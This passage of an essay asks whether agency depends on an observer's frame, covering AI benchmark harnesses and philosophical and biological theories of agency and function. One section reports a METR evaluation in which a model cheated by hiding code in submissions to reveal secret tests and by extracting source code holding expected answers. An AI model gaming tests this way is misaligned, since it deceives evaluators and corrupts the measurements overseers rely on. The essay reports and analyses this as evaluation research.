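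That is a good argument against harnesses built for a single game, but the Provider Adapter isn't built for one. OpenAI says it uses the same two features in its general products, ChatGPT and Codex. In OpenAI's experiment on the public games, turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its finding.

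Astra's two scores don't contradict each other, because they measure the model in different harnesses. Even the lower score depends on a harness, although The Decoder describes the benchmark as a test of pure model performance. The weights can't play a game until some program feeds them the screen, and the Standard harness also supplies a kind of memory by passing on the model's notes. ARC Prize considers this harness neutral, and it may be the best choice for comparing companies. OpenAI's may be better for predicting what customers will get.

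People can also misread the scores by comparing results from different harnesses. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize has since promised to publish results for both harnesses, clearly labelled. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing which harness produced them.

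### When cheating counts as success

A measurement can also depend on what counts as reaching the goal. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time human experts on each task, then fit a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon also measures performance rather than agency.

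In June 2026, METR found this hard to calculate for GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
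|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and regards anything above 16 hours as beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. The middle estimate is especially uncertain because leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

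The model did exactly the same things in all three rows. A model that hides code in a submission to expose the tests is steering towards something with some skill. It has found a good method if the goal is to pass the tests, but it has failed if the goal is to solve the problem within the rules. METR has a reason to prefer the second reading, because it defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On that reading, 11.3 hours estimates how well the model does what METR asked, which may differ from how well it does what it was trying to do.

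METR also thinks the rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts in the surrounding software and the exact wording of the tasks. If so, even the statement that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats describes the model's weights together with a particular set of instructions.

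## Is there a boundary and a goal that no observer has to choose?

Some theoretical biologists and philosophers think organisms are agents whatever an observer chooses, because their boundaries and goals come from the way they keep themselves in existence. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, and dies if the repairs fail, so no observer has to decide where it ends. People who test a language model do have to decide whether they are studying its weights, one conversation or a whole booking system that uses it.

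### An identity of its own

Many things hold together without an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues mention planetary systems, which gravity holds together, and clocks, whose parts interlock. But they argue that what counts as part of a clock still depends on someone using it to tell the time. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact gets its identity from people, whereas an organism has its own.

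Their full definition describes an agent as a network of processes:

- Every process in the network depends on at least one of the others and enables at least one of the others. Cut off from the network, each would tend to run down.
- The environment consists of the outside processes that can affect the network and that the network affects.
- The network can continue only under certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which depend partly on the environment.
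- The network changes how it interacts with the environment, in ways that help to maintain some of its processes.

The third condition is the source of an agent's goals. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the laws of nature, a bacterium can fail to find enough sugar. Whatever it is doing at the moment, there is something it has to do to survive, whether or not anyone is watching.

Barandiaran and colleagues even refer to "the frame of reference of the agent itself". For example, a biologist sees a bacterium swimming through space towards food. The bacterium detects only a chemical concentration that rises and falls as it moves, and the space is part of the biologist's description. On this account, agency does involve a point of view, but it is the agent's own.

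Abel and colleagues borrowed from this definition but replaced the system that defines its own individuality with an observer who must first determine which entity they mean. They then argue that individuality depends on a frame, which is much easier to show for their version than for the original. They expect frame dependence to hold under any change in the definition of agency, but they don't discuss what happens if the system draws its own boundary.

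The regress argument doesn't rule out the view that agency is relative to a frame, though. An endless chain of observers is a problem if an agent exists only once somebody has picked it out. But a frame is a set of choices that someone could make, and a system can count as an agent in that frame even if nobody makes them. In the same way, a passenger can be at rest relative to the train even if nobody has thought about it. The case for an intrinsic boundary therefore depends on whether organisms draw one themselves.

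### How a cell keeps itself going

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) distinguish processes from constraints to explain how an organism could do this. A process is a change, such as a chemical reaction. A constraint affects a process but stays the same while the process takes place. For example, an enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged.

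Most constraints owe nothing to the processes they affect. A sloping plank guides a ball as it rolls, but the rolling doesn't make or repair the plank. In a cell, the influence runs in both directions:

1. Enzymes inside the cell help to turn raw materials into fats.
2. The fats replace worn-out parts of the membrane.
3. The membrane keeps the enzymes and raw materials together, so that the reactions can continue, including those that make new enzymes.

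Biologists call this mutual dependence organisational closure. The system is closed in the sense that each constraint depends on at least one other and helps to maintain at least one other, but it still takes in food and gives off heat. Unlike a Markov blanket, which is a pattern in probabilities, organisational closure also explains why the boundary continues to exist.

A thermostat controls the flow of heat into a room, but the heat doesn't rebuild the thermostat's sensor or switch. A thermostat left in a drawer for a year will probably still work. Montévil and Mossio use the thermostat as the classic example of homeostasis, the ability to keep some quantity steady, which organisms share with some artefacts. They point out that the parts of a computer don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart, whereas the parts of an organism can't last long without the whole.

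Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) argue that closure is a distinct kind of causation and that it separates biological systems from other natural ones. The water cycle is a circle of causes but lacks closure, because the water that evaporates from the sea, falls on the hills and runs back doesn't maintain the hills that channel it. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, add that closure gives a system a purpose, because what the system does helps determine whether it can go on existing.

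Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, treats organisational closure and an internal objective function as separate requirements for autonomous agency, with the objective function supplying the goal. He thinks only organisms have so far met both requirements.

### What closure leaves open

Montévil and Mossio say that something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and the timescale on which it happens. An enzyme is a constraint during a reaction that lasts a thousandth of a second, but over a week it is a product that the cell has to replace as it wears out. So one has to specify a timescale to say which parts of a cell are constraints.

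Defenders of closure can reasonably answer that the reaction sets the timescale. To find out whether an enzyme survives the reaction it speeds up, an observer has to watch for as long as the reaction takes. One can also ask whether the constraints in a set maintain each other on at least one timescale, and the answer is the same for every observer.

But if any timescales are allowed, closure may be too easy to find. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that many simple systems that don't seem alive would have it. Even the thermostat may belong to a closed system. In a cold country it helps to keep a family alive, and the family replaces its batteries. The closed system would then be the whole household, including the thermostat. Similarly, a person and her gut bacteria depend on each other. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat tools and those features of the environment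 that depend on the agent.

These results don't make the thermostat an agent on its own, and a defender of closure could accept that a household and a person both have real boundaries. A defender could also treat closure as a guide to building useful models of organisms rather than as a definition of them. That would weaken the objection, but also the claim that the boundary exists whatever the modeller does.

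A single body can also contain several self-maintaining networks. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to metabolism, and they allow networks made of habits or patterns of brain activity. This helps explain why people pursue goals that have little to do with staying alive. But suppose smoking is a self-maintaining habit. Lighting a cigarette then serves the norm of the habit and violates the norm of the body. Both norms could be real, but whether the smoker has achieved her goal depends on which network one considers.

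The source of action raises another difficulty, which is clearest in the equations that Barandiaran and colleagues use:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S).

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The system and environment have the same role in the first two equations. In the third, the system is the agent because for some period T it changes one of the conditions, *p*, as a diver does when she jumps off a cliff. If the modeller lists *p* as one more variable, the asymmetry between system and environment disappears. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some conditions, such as the diver's relation to the edge of the cliff, can't be rewritten as variables.

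People who agree about closure in general may also disagree about the details. According to *Closure, causal*, a short summary of the idea, biologists have not settled on a single definition. Moreno argues that we need to study how living things came to have agency in order to understand paradoxical cases of minimal agents and learn how to build artificial ones. That may be the best way to choose between definitions, but it assumes that organisms are the right examples.

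### Goals from a history of selection

A system's past could also fix its goals, even if it does nothing to maintain itself. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed this idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Millikan calls pumping its proper function, because hearts exist today partly as a result of earlier hearts having pumped. The noise did nothing to bring about later hearts. Roughly, an item has the proper function F if

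- it is a copy of earlier items;
- some of those items did F, thanks to features that the copy shares;
- the item exists partly because they did F.

A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, so the account allows for failure. A heart also has its function whether or not anyone finds it useful. Millikan also allows for derived functions, which a new device gets from whatever produced it. An inventor's first thermostat can therefore have the function of keeping a room at the set temperature before anyone has copied it.

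On Millikan's account, later thermostats have a proper function of their own if manufacturers keep making them because earlier ones kept rooms warm. So the thermostat has a purpose, even though it fails the test of self-maintenance. This purpose depends on what designers and customers once wanted, but not on what an observer now thinks. The thermostat's goal is to keep rooms warm, not to output whatever it outputs, because people bought thermostats to keep rooms warm.

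A well-known objection comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of a man. The copy would walk and talk like the original, but it would have no history of selection and therefore no proper functions. Millikan accepted this conclusion. People who find the conclusion incredible usually think a creature's goals depend on what the creature is like now.

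A system's history may also be consistent with more than one goal. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, and in its ancestors' ponds most of these were flies. We can say that its ancestors survived because they caught flies, because they caught food, or because they caught small dark moving things. Millikan would say that the snap's function is to catch food, because the rest of the frog needed food. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, objected that the evolutionary explanation works just as well with any of these descriptions, as long as they reliably apply to the same things.

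Someone also has to say how much of the past counts. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. If only recent selection matters, a feather that now helps a bird fly has flight as a function, whatever it did at first, but "recent" has to be defined. There may be a sensible biological definition, such as the period in which selection last maintained the trait, but a historical account has to include it.

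### Information that a system needs to survive

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert use self-maintenance to measure meaningful information in *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-Equilibrium Statistical Physics* (2018). A system has information about its environment, in the ordinary mathematical sense, whenever their states are correlated. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call that information semantic, or meaningful, only if the system needs it to keep existing.

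To find out, one compares what actually happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations. The measure of how well the system persists is called its viability:

V = −H(X_τ).

H(X_τ) is the entropy of the system's state at a later time τ, which measures how uncertain that state is. Viability is high when the system is likely to be in one of a few states. The value of the information is then

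ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

Suppose food is equally likely to be to the left or right of a bacterium, and the bacterium's inner state matches the food's location. It survives 90% of the time. If someone randomizes the inner state so that it no longer depends on the food's location, the bacterium survives only 50% of the time. For simplicity, assume that a living bacterium is always in the same state and that a dead one is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 other states.

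| | Chance of surviving | Entropy later |
|---|---|---|
| Inner state matches the food's location | 0.9 | 1.5 bits |
| Match scrambled | 0.5 | 6.0 bits |

The value of the information is about 4.5 bits. The amount of semantic information is measured separately, as the least correlation that would keep viability as high as it is. Here it is 1 bit, enough to distinguish left from right. If the bacterium's state also matched the colour of a lamp that didn't affect its survival, it would have 2 bits of ordinary information but still only 1 bit of semantic information.

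Scrambling the match between a thermostat's reading and the room's temperature doesn't affect how long the thermostat lasts, so the thermostat has no semantic information about the room. The result changes if the system is the whole house, because the house's survival does depend on the match. Without a working thermostat, the pipes may freeze and burst in winter.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise that their measure depends on how one divides the world into system and environment, on the timescale and on the starting conditions. They say a scientist can choose these or search for the ones that give the most semantic information. The search would replace three choices with a general rule that gives the same answer to everyone who uses it, but somebody would still have to argue that more semantic information means a better boundary.

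An observer also has to choose what counts as persistence. A Pacific salmon finds its way up a river, spawns and dies. If viability is measured for one fish, its information about the river may add little to its viability or even reduce it. For a population of salmon over several generations, the same information is essential. Low entropy is also only a rough measure of staying alive, since a frozen bacterium may be in a more predictable state than an active one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's framework can use other measures of viability, but someone has to choose which one.

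### The most integrated set of parts

Integrated information theory defines boundaries without reference to a system's survival. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed it as a theory of consciousness. It starts from the idea that a system is a real unit if its parts affect each other so much that it can't be divided without losing something.

For a candidate set of parts M, the calculation looks for the cut that makes the least difference. A simplified version of the formula is

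φ(M) = min over cuts *c* of D( *p*(next | now), *p_c*(next | now) ).

The first probability describes what the parts will do next, given their present state. The second describes what they would do if random noise replaced the signals crossing the cut in one direction. D measures the difference between the two. The theory then compares overlapping sets of parts and draws the boundary around the one with the highest φ. (The full calculation also considers what caused the present state, and the choice of D has changed between versions.)

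Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and a thermostat turns the heating on after a cold minute and off after a warm one. Heating makes the room warm in the next minute, and without heating it is cold. The room and the thermostat each depend only on the other.

| Candidate system | φ |
|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | 0 |
| Room alone | 0 |
| Thermostat and room together | 1 bit |

The thermostat alone scores 0 because its present output has no direct effect on its next one. For the pair, cutting either connection makes an outcome that was certain only 50% likely, which loses 1 bit. The calculation therefore puts the boundary around both the thermostat and the room, leaving nothing outside for the thermostat to steer. The example shows that the most integrated system need not be the one people would call the agent, though a supporter of the theory could object that a real room isn't a single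 part with two states.

Larissa Albantakis and colleagues apply the theory to agency in *A Macro Agent and Its Actions* (2021). They argue that an agent needs a causal border separating it from its environment, and that this border can exist at a coarser level than that of the smallest parts. In a simulated agent with a small neural network, they found that integration was highest when they grouped some of the parts together. The same rule of taking the maximum can therefore determine the level of description as well as the boundary.

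That is an advantage over the causal tests, which need someone to list the right variables first. But the calculation still needs a complete causal model of the smallest parts, with their possible states and the length of a time step. It also quickly becomes impractical as parts are added, because ten parts already form 1,023 possible systems, before counting the different ways to cut or group them. In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia describe the mathematical measurement of agency as still in its infancy. Measuring integration also doesn't identify what a system is trying to do, so the theory would need a separate account of goals.

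### Three proposals from 2026

Recent work has tried to fill some of these gaps, though it is too new to have much independent support. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object that predicting a system from the intentional stance doesn't explain how the system starts its own actions, so they look for a mechanism inside it.

Ohmura and colleagues start from the idea that some facts about a system can't change unless more basic facts change too. For example, "upstairs is warmer than downstairs" can't stop being true unless one of the two temperatures changes. Philosophers say this fact supervenes on the temperatures. Suppose a heating controller works through a list of such relations, first making upstairs warmer, then making downstairs warmer. The temperatures alone don't determine which relation comes next. A separate rule sets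 the order, and the controller changes the temperatures to match. Ohmura and colleagues think a similar process, with beliefs and desires in place of the list, could let a person determine her own actions without violating the laws of physics.

But the controller has to store its place in the list somewhere, perhaps in a memory chip. If the chip's state counts among the basic facts, then those facts do determine what the controller will aim for next. So whether the order is independent of the lower level seems to depend on what the lower level includes. Ohmura and colleagues also set aside how a system draws its own boundary, and take the division between system and environment as given. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and full self-determination. They accept that researchers may differ about which level qualifies as agency.

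López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, stay closer to biology. They complain that if an agent is anything for which an observer can identify a preferred state, then flames, hurricanes and thermostats will qualify. They place Barandiaran and colleagues among those whose tests are too permissive, which seems unfair, since the 2009 definition requires a system to produce its own boundary and norms. Their own theory separates four capacities that people often run together:

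| Capacity | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the constraints that make it up |
| Goal-directedness | It tends to maintain the conditions for its survival |
| Agency | It anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with the environment accordingly |
| Open-endedness | It can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as surviving |

A cell could therefore maintain itself without yet being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe what a self-producing system loses when they delete particular relations from a diagram of it, and they want researchers to test the results experimentally. They don't claim that evolution goes through these stages in order. They also emphasise that a cell replaces its parts at different speeds, so a description that leaves out time can't show how the cell maintains itself.

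They acknowledge that their theory depends on scale. An enzyme may carry out one reaction and be the product of another, and they say such roles can change with the scale and with what a researcher is trying to explain. A diagram is only a proposal about which part plays which role, and evidence has to show whether a real organism works that way. Defenders of intrinsic agency could accept this, since a claim that specifies its scale can still be true or false for everyone. But the theory is a research programme and hasn't yet shown that only one scale is right.

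*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* makes a bolder claim, that a quantity called bi-predictability is intrinsic to any interaction. It is the share of information that a system's state S and action A have in common with the next state S′:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / ( H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) ).

MI is the information that S and A give about S′, and H again measures uncertainty. When there is no action, A drops out and P can't exceed 0.5. A simulated double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) scored about 0.48, while HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot controlled by trained policies, scored 0.33. The paper takes the lower score, together with a difference between how hard it is to predict forwards and backwards, as a sign of agency.

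The thermostat's P depends on whether its output counts as an action, even though its behavior is the same either way. In the three-temperature room, it alternates between "on" at 20 degrees and "off" at 21. Temperature, output and next temperature each have 1 bit of uncertainty, and the first two predict the third exactly. P is therefore 1/3, the same to two decimal places as for the running robot. If one treats the output as part of the mechanism and leaves out A, P is 1/2, the highest possible value.

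The other sign of agency also follows from how one sets up the calculation. The difference between forward and backward uncertainty is

H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) = H(S′) − H(S, A).

If S and S′ are the same quantity at successive moments, and the system has settled into a steady pattern, then H(S′) equals H(S) and the difference is −H(A | S). The paper's first condition for agency uses the same quantity without the minus sign. If the model of a pendulum includes no action, the difference has to be zero, so finding it close to zero doesn't show that pendulums lack agency.

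The measure may still be useful for monitoring. In 168 trials in which researchers disturbed the robot or its surroundings, the measure and related quantities detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while a method based on reward detected 44.0%. But P measures an interaction, in the paper's words, "at the chosen level of description", and no one can apply its formula without first deciding which quantities are states and which are actions.

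## If agency is relative to a frame, is it still real?

Even if a system's boundary, causal variables, goals and adaptation all depend on someone's choices, it doesn't automatically follow that its agency does. Abel and colleagues treat agency as a conjunction, in which a system has to meet every condition, and infer that agency depends on a frame because each condition does.

But a conjunction can have the same truth value under every description even when its parts don't. Suppose a device has only two reasonable descriptions. Under one, it is the source of its action but has no goal, and under the other, it has a goal but isn't the source of its action. Both properties depend on the description, but the device isn't an agent under either description because it never has both properties at once.

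A single condition can also settle whether something is an agent in every frame. A rock doesn't change its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change, whichever of its features someone measures. If it fails that condition in every reasonable frame, it isn't an agent in any of them, even if its boundary can be drawn in many ways. Whether a thermostat is an agent can depend on whether the frame includes its designers, but that doesn't show that the answer changes for rocks or people.

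### Needing a frame and varying with it

Abel and colleagues mainly claim that any measurement of a system's agency needs a reference frame. Taken literally, this is compatible with agency being the same in every frame. Suppose a builder calculates the length of a ladder from the positions of its two ends. She needs axes to do this, but her choice of axes doesn't affect the answer. If she measures along the floor and up the wall, the ends are 3 metres apart horizontally and 4 metres apart vertically, so the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. If she lays one axis along the ladder, the distances are 5 and 0 metres, and the length is still 5 metres.

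Abel and colleagues also call the commitments in a frame "arbitrary", although much of their evidence shows only that several are plausible. For example, a country can sensibly set the legal age of adulthood at 18 or 21, but not at 4 or 60. A 19-year-old is an adult under one sensible rule but not the other, while a 40-year-old is an adult under both. Similarly, whether the thermostat is an agent may depend on which plausible frame we choose, while a person looking for her keys may be an agent under all of them.

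So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that some systems, probably including the thermostat, count as agents in one reasonable frame and not in another. To support their conclusion that this is true of every system, Abel and colleagues would need to find, for each one, a reasonable frame in which it meets all the conditions and another in which it fails at least one.

### Does the argument prove too much?

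The same reasoning seems to apply to hurricanes. Someone has to decide where a storm ends, which quantities to measure and how fast the wind must blow for the storm to count as a hurricane. If those choices make hurricanes relative to a frame, then mountains, tigers and recessions are too, and the argument shows little about agency in particular.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used John Conway's Game of Life to show how general the issue is. The game is a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the whole physics of the world, and nothing in it is hidden. Yet people who watch the grid soon start to describe "gliders", groups of five cells that travel diagonally. No cell ever moves, so the glider exists only in a description that treats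 a changing group of cells as one thing. With about 10¹³ cells, one could build a machine that plays chess. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next configuration by working out the best move, without calculating the states of trillions of cells.

Physicists also describe the same matter in different ways, as particles at one scale and as a continuous substance at another. Wallace (2024) applies Dennett's idea to these descriptions. He thinks that patterns explain part of how they fit together, and that the rest of the explanation comes from treating mathematical structure as more basic than any list of things. If we had to doubt the reality of everything that appears only at some level of description, we would have to doubt that water is real.

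The best reply for Abel and colleagues is to accept the comparison, since they don't claim that agency is unreal or that only agency needs a frame. But accepting it makes their thesis less surprising, and they must still explain what, if anything, is special about agency. One possible answer is that two meteorologists who define hurricanes by different wind speeds can exchange records and work out which storms the other would count, while people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent have no agreed way to do the same.

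### What physics has that the study of agency lacks

Velocity is a useful comparison because it is relative and nobody thinks it is a matter of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100. If *v* is a velocity relative to the platform and *u* is the velocity of the train, then the velocity relative to the train is

*v*′ = *v* − *u* = 105 − 100 = 5.

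(At speeds close to that of light, the rule is more complicated.) If another passenger walks the same way at 3 kilometres an hour, her velocity relative to the platform is 103 kilometres an hour. The difference between the two passengers' velocities is 2 kilometres an hour in both frames. People on the train and on the platform can also agree about how quickly the train slows down when it brakes.

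The study of agency has some candidates for the same roles, mostly from work on boundaries and causal models.

| | Velocity | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Which frames one may use | Those that move steadily, without speeding up or turning | Perhaps those whose variables someone can measure and change |
| How to convert between them | Subtract the velocity of the new frame | Partial methods for moving a boundary or simplifying a causal model |
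| What stays the same | Differences in velocity, and acceleration | Perhaps the reward that a fixed policy earns, or the system's response to a given intervention |

Abel and colleagues give neither a rule for converting between frames nor a quantity that stays the same across them. They suspect that the building blocks for a formal theory already exist, and they may be right, but two differences between agency and velocity will make the theory hard to build.

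Unlike a change of reference frame for velocity, a change of variables often works in only one direction. Someone who knows the passenger's velocity relative to the platform can calculate it relative to the train, and then convert it back. But the mouse's MEG score falls from 0.19 to 0 when the observer leaves out the cheese's position. Anyone with the fuller description can work out the score of 0, but nobody can recover 0.19 from the poorer description, because it gives better and worse cheese-finders the same score.

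The other difference is that a test for goals or adaptation looks more like a definition than a frame of reference. Two clubs can disagree about whether a man is tall while agreeing that his height is 183 centimetres. Likewise, a householder and an engineer may agree on everything the thermostat does but apply different standards for having a goal. They could settle most of their dispute by saying which standard they mean. The choice of boundary and variables is closer to a physicist's frame, because it affects what the observer measures, not just what the observer calls the result.

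### Hearts, chairs and computers

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, distinguished features intrinsic to a thing from features it has only relative to an observer. Hearts pump blood and green leaves carry out photosynthesis whether or not anyone is interested. A natural object might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it or regards it as one.

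Searle put computation in the same category as chairs. Electronic circuits have voltages, and people decide which voltage counts as 0 and which as 1. He thought that if a system only had to allow such an interpretation to be a computer, almost anything would be one. He claimed that the wall behind him was, by that standard, running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program.

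Searle noted that we classify thermostats and carburettors by the physical effects they produce. This is why nobody says that one could make a carburettor out of pigeons, though one of the writers he quotes does say that trained pigeons could carry out a computation. So it seems to be an intrinsic fact that a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room. Whether it has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees is a separate question. If that goal is only an interpretation of its switching, then the goal is relative to an observer, even though the thermostat's effect on the temperature is intrinsic.

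Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out his wall running Wordstar, for example by requiring the right causal relations between program states. But he thought computation still wouldn't be intrinsic, because a physical state would count as computational only under an interpretation. Similarly, a rule that excludes silly frames would stop a rock from counting as an agent, but the thermostat could still be an agent relative to some of the remaining frames but not others.

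### The rock that runs every program

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued in more detail for a conclusion like Searle's. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is a set of states with rules for which state follows which. Putnam's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between two states, A and B.
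2. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its surroundings affect it all the time, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Call its states during the seven successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇.
3. Define the physical state *a* as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇", and *b* as "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆".
4. The rock now goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. One can do the same for any other automaton of this kind.

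This has the same defect as the copying function, because someone can choose the states only after learning what happened. Chalmers makes the objection precise by arguing that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's rules in circumstances that didn't arise. Putnam's construction doesn't imply that the rock would still have gone on to *b* if something had jolted it at 12:03. Most automata also have states they don't visit on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

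Chalmers then finds that this reply isn't enough, because a system with a clock and a dial reliably implements every automaton that has no inputs, including the states that a particular run leaves out. The clock goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind.

Adding inputs helps, since a clock keeps ticking whatever the input is. But a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs still implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. Given a dial and such a record, a device that always outputs 0 would also be running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

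Chalmers's solution is to divide the automaton's state into parts and require each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must affect each other in the same way the parts do. A fake implementation could meet this requirement only if every region kept a record of what all the others had recorded. A fake with three parts would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, in 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his account ought to exclude even these impossibly large fakes, and he leaves that problem open.

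Observers can still choose which automaton to talk about, because most physical systems implement more than one. But whether a system implements a particular automaton is an objective question. Chalmers suggests that mental properties might belong to a system paired with an automaton, so that one computer running two sufficiently complex programs could have two minds. Agency could likewise be a property of a system paired with a frame.

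Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. This might matter if a mind depends only on what actually happens, but it matters less for agency, which is a capacity. If someone cuts a thermostat's wire on a warm day, the heating stays off, as it would have anyway, but the thermostat can no longer warm the room.

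### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett judges whether a description captures something real by how much it compresses the data. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, making five black bars. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter description gives the rule for the bars and lists the dots that break it. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that the rule takes 100 bits and each exception takes 10. If nine dots break the rule, the description takes 190 bits. If every dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, the list of exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing, and the picture no longer has the pattern.

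According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different eyes might not notice the bars in his example, but the bars would still be there. Agency could then be real without being intrinsic in Searle's sense. If describing a system by its goal greatly shortens an account of what it does, the pattern is in the system's behaviour regardless of who observes it.

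Two different patterns can both be real. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and allows for fewer. If both patterns are real, both men can get rich, and neither has to be wrong. Similarly, "on at 19 and 20, off at 21" and "keep the room near 20" both shorten the record of what a thermostat does. The philosopher James McAllister raised a similar problem for science in general. Because data contain many patterns, scientists need some way to tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon in the world.

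Dennett and Donald Davidson disagreed about how much is left to the observer. Davidson compared rival interpretations of someone's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and temperature is no less real for having two scales. Dennett thought the comparison was flawed because rival interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions. Two observers might agree about most of what a woman believes and wants, but disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will kill herself. If both are right about equally often in the long run, and neither can improve by learning from mistakes, Dennett thought that no deeper fact would make one interpretation the true one, so the choice would be up to the observer.

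That is more relativity than there is in physics, where a train passenger and someone on the platform give different speeds for the same ball but agree about whether it will hit the window. Even so, Dennett doesn't accept every interpretation. He remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test: a physical system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. For a thermostat, the program can be as simple as "contacts closed means on". For Putnam's rock, the program would normally have to list, minute by minute, which physical states count as *a* and which as *b*. The test would therefore exclude the rock without relying on what the observer finds natural.

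### Rules for choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest one could turn Dennett's intentional stance into a principle that selects frames by how well they predict or explain. Other principles are possible, and each leaves something for people to decide.

| Rule | What it excludes | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
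| Predictive success | Goals that don't help to predict anything | Who is predicting, and with what resources |
| Brevity | Long lists that someone fitted to the behaviour afterwards | The language, and how many errors to tolerate |
| Well-defined interventions | Variables that nobody can measure or change separately | Which of the remaining models to use |
| Agreement across all admissible frames | Verdicts that only some of the frames support | Which frames are admissible |

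If predictive accuracy were all that mattered, we could do away with agents altogether. A complete physical description predicts at least as well as any other, so we should always prefer it, even for people. Dennett avoids this by also considering how difficult the calculation is, though that depends on who is calculating. We can easily predict that someone will duck when a brick comes towards them, but we have no hope of doing so by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from there to the muscles.

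Brevity depends less on the observer, because a short description exists whether or not anyone can find it. But it doesn't single out one description, since Jones's short description with many errors and Brown's longer one with few may be equally good. Requiring well-defined interventions doesn't settle which is better either, and it still allows both a model of the thermostat alone and one that includes its designers.

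Under the rule of agreement, something is an agent only if it counts as one in every admissible frame, and a non-agent only if it counts as an agent in none. By the same rule, the 40-year-old is an adult, the 4-year-old isn't, and the 19-year-old is undecided. The thermostat would probably be undecided too, which seems a fair description of the dispute. But a single strange frame can remove a verdict that holds in all the others, so the rule's reliability depends on which frames are admitted. The rule makes most sense as a last step, after requiring well-defined interventions and discarding frames that neither predict well nor shorten the description.

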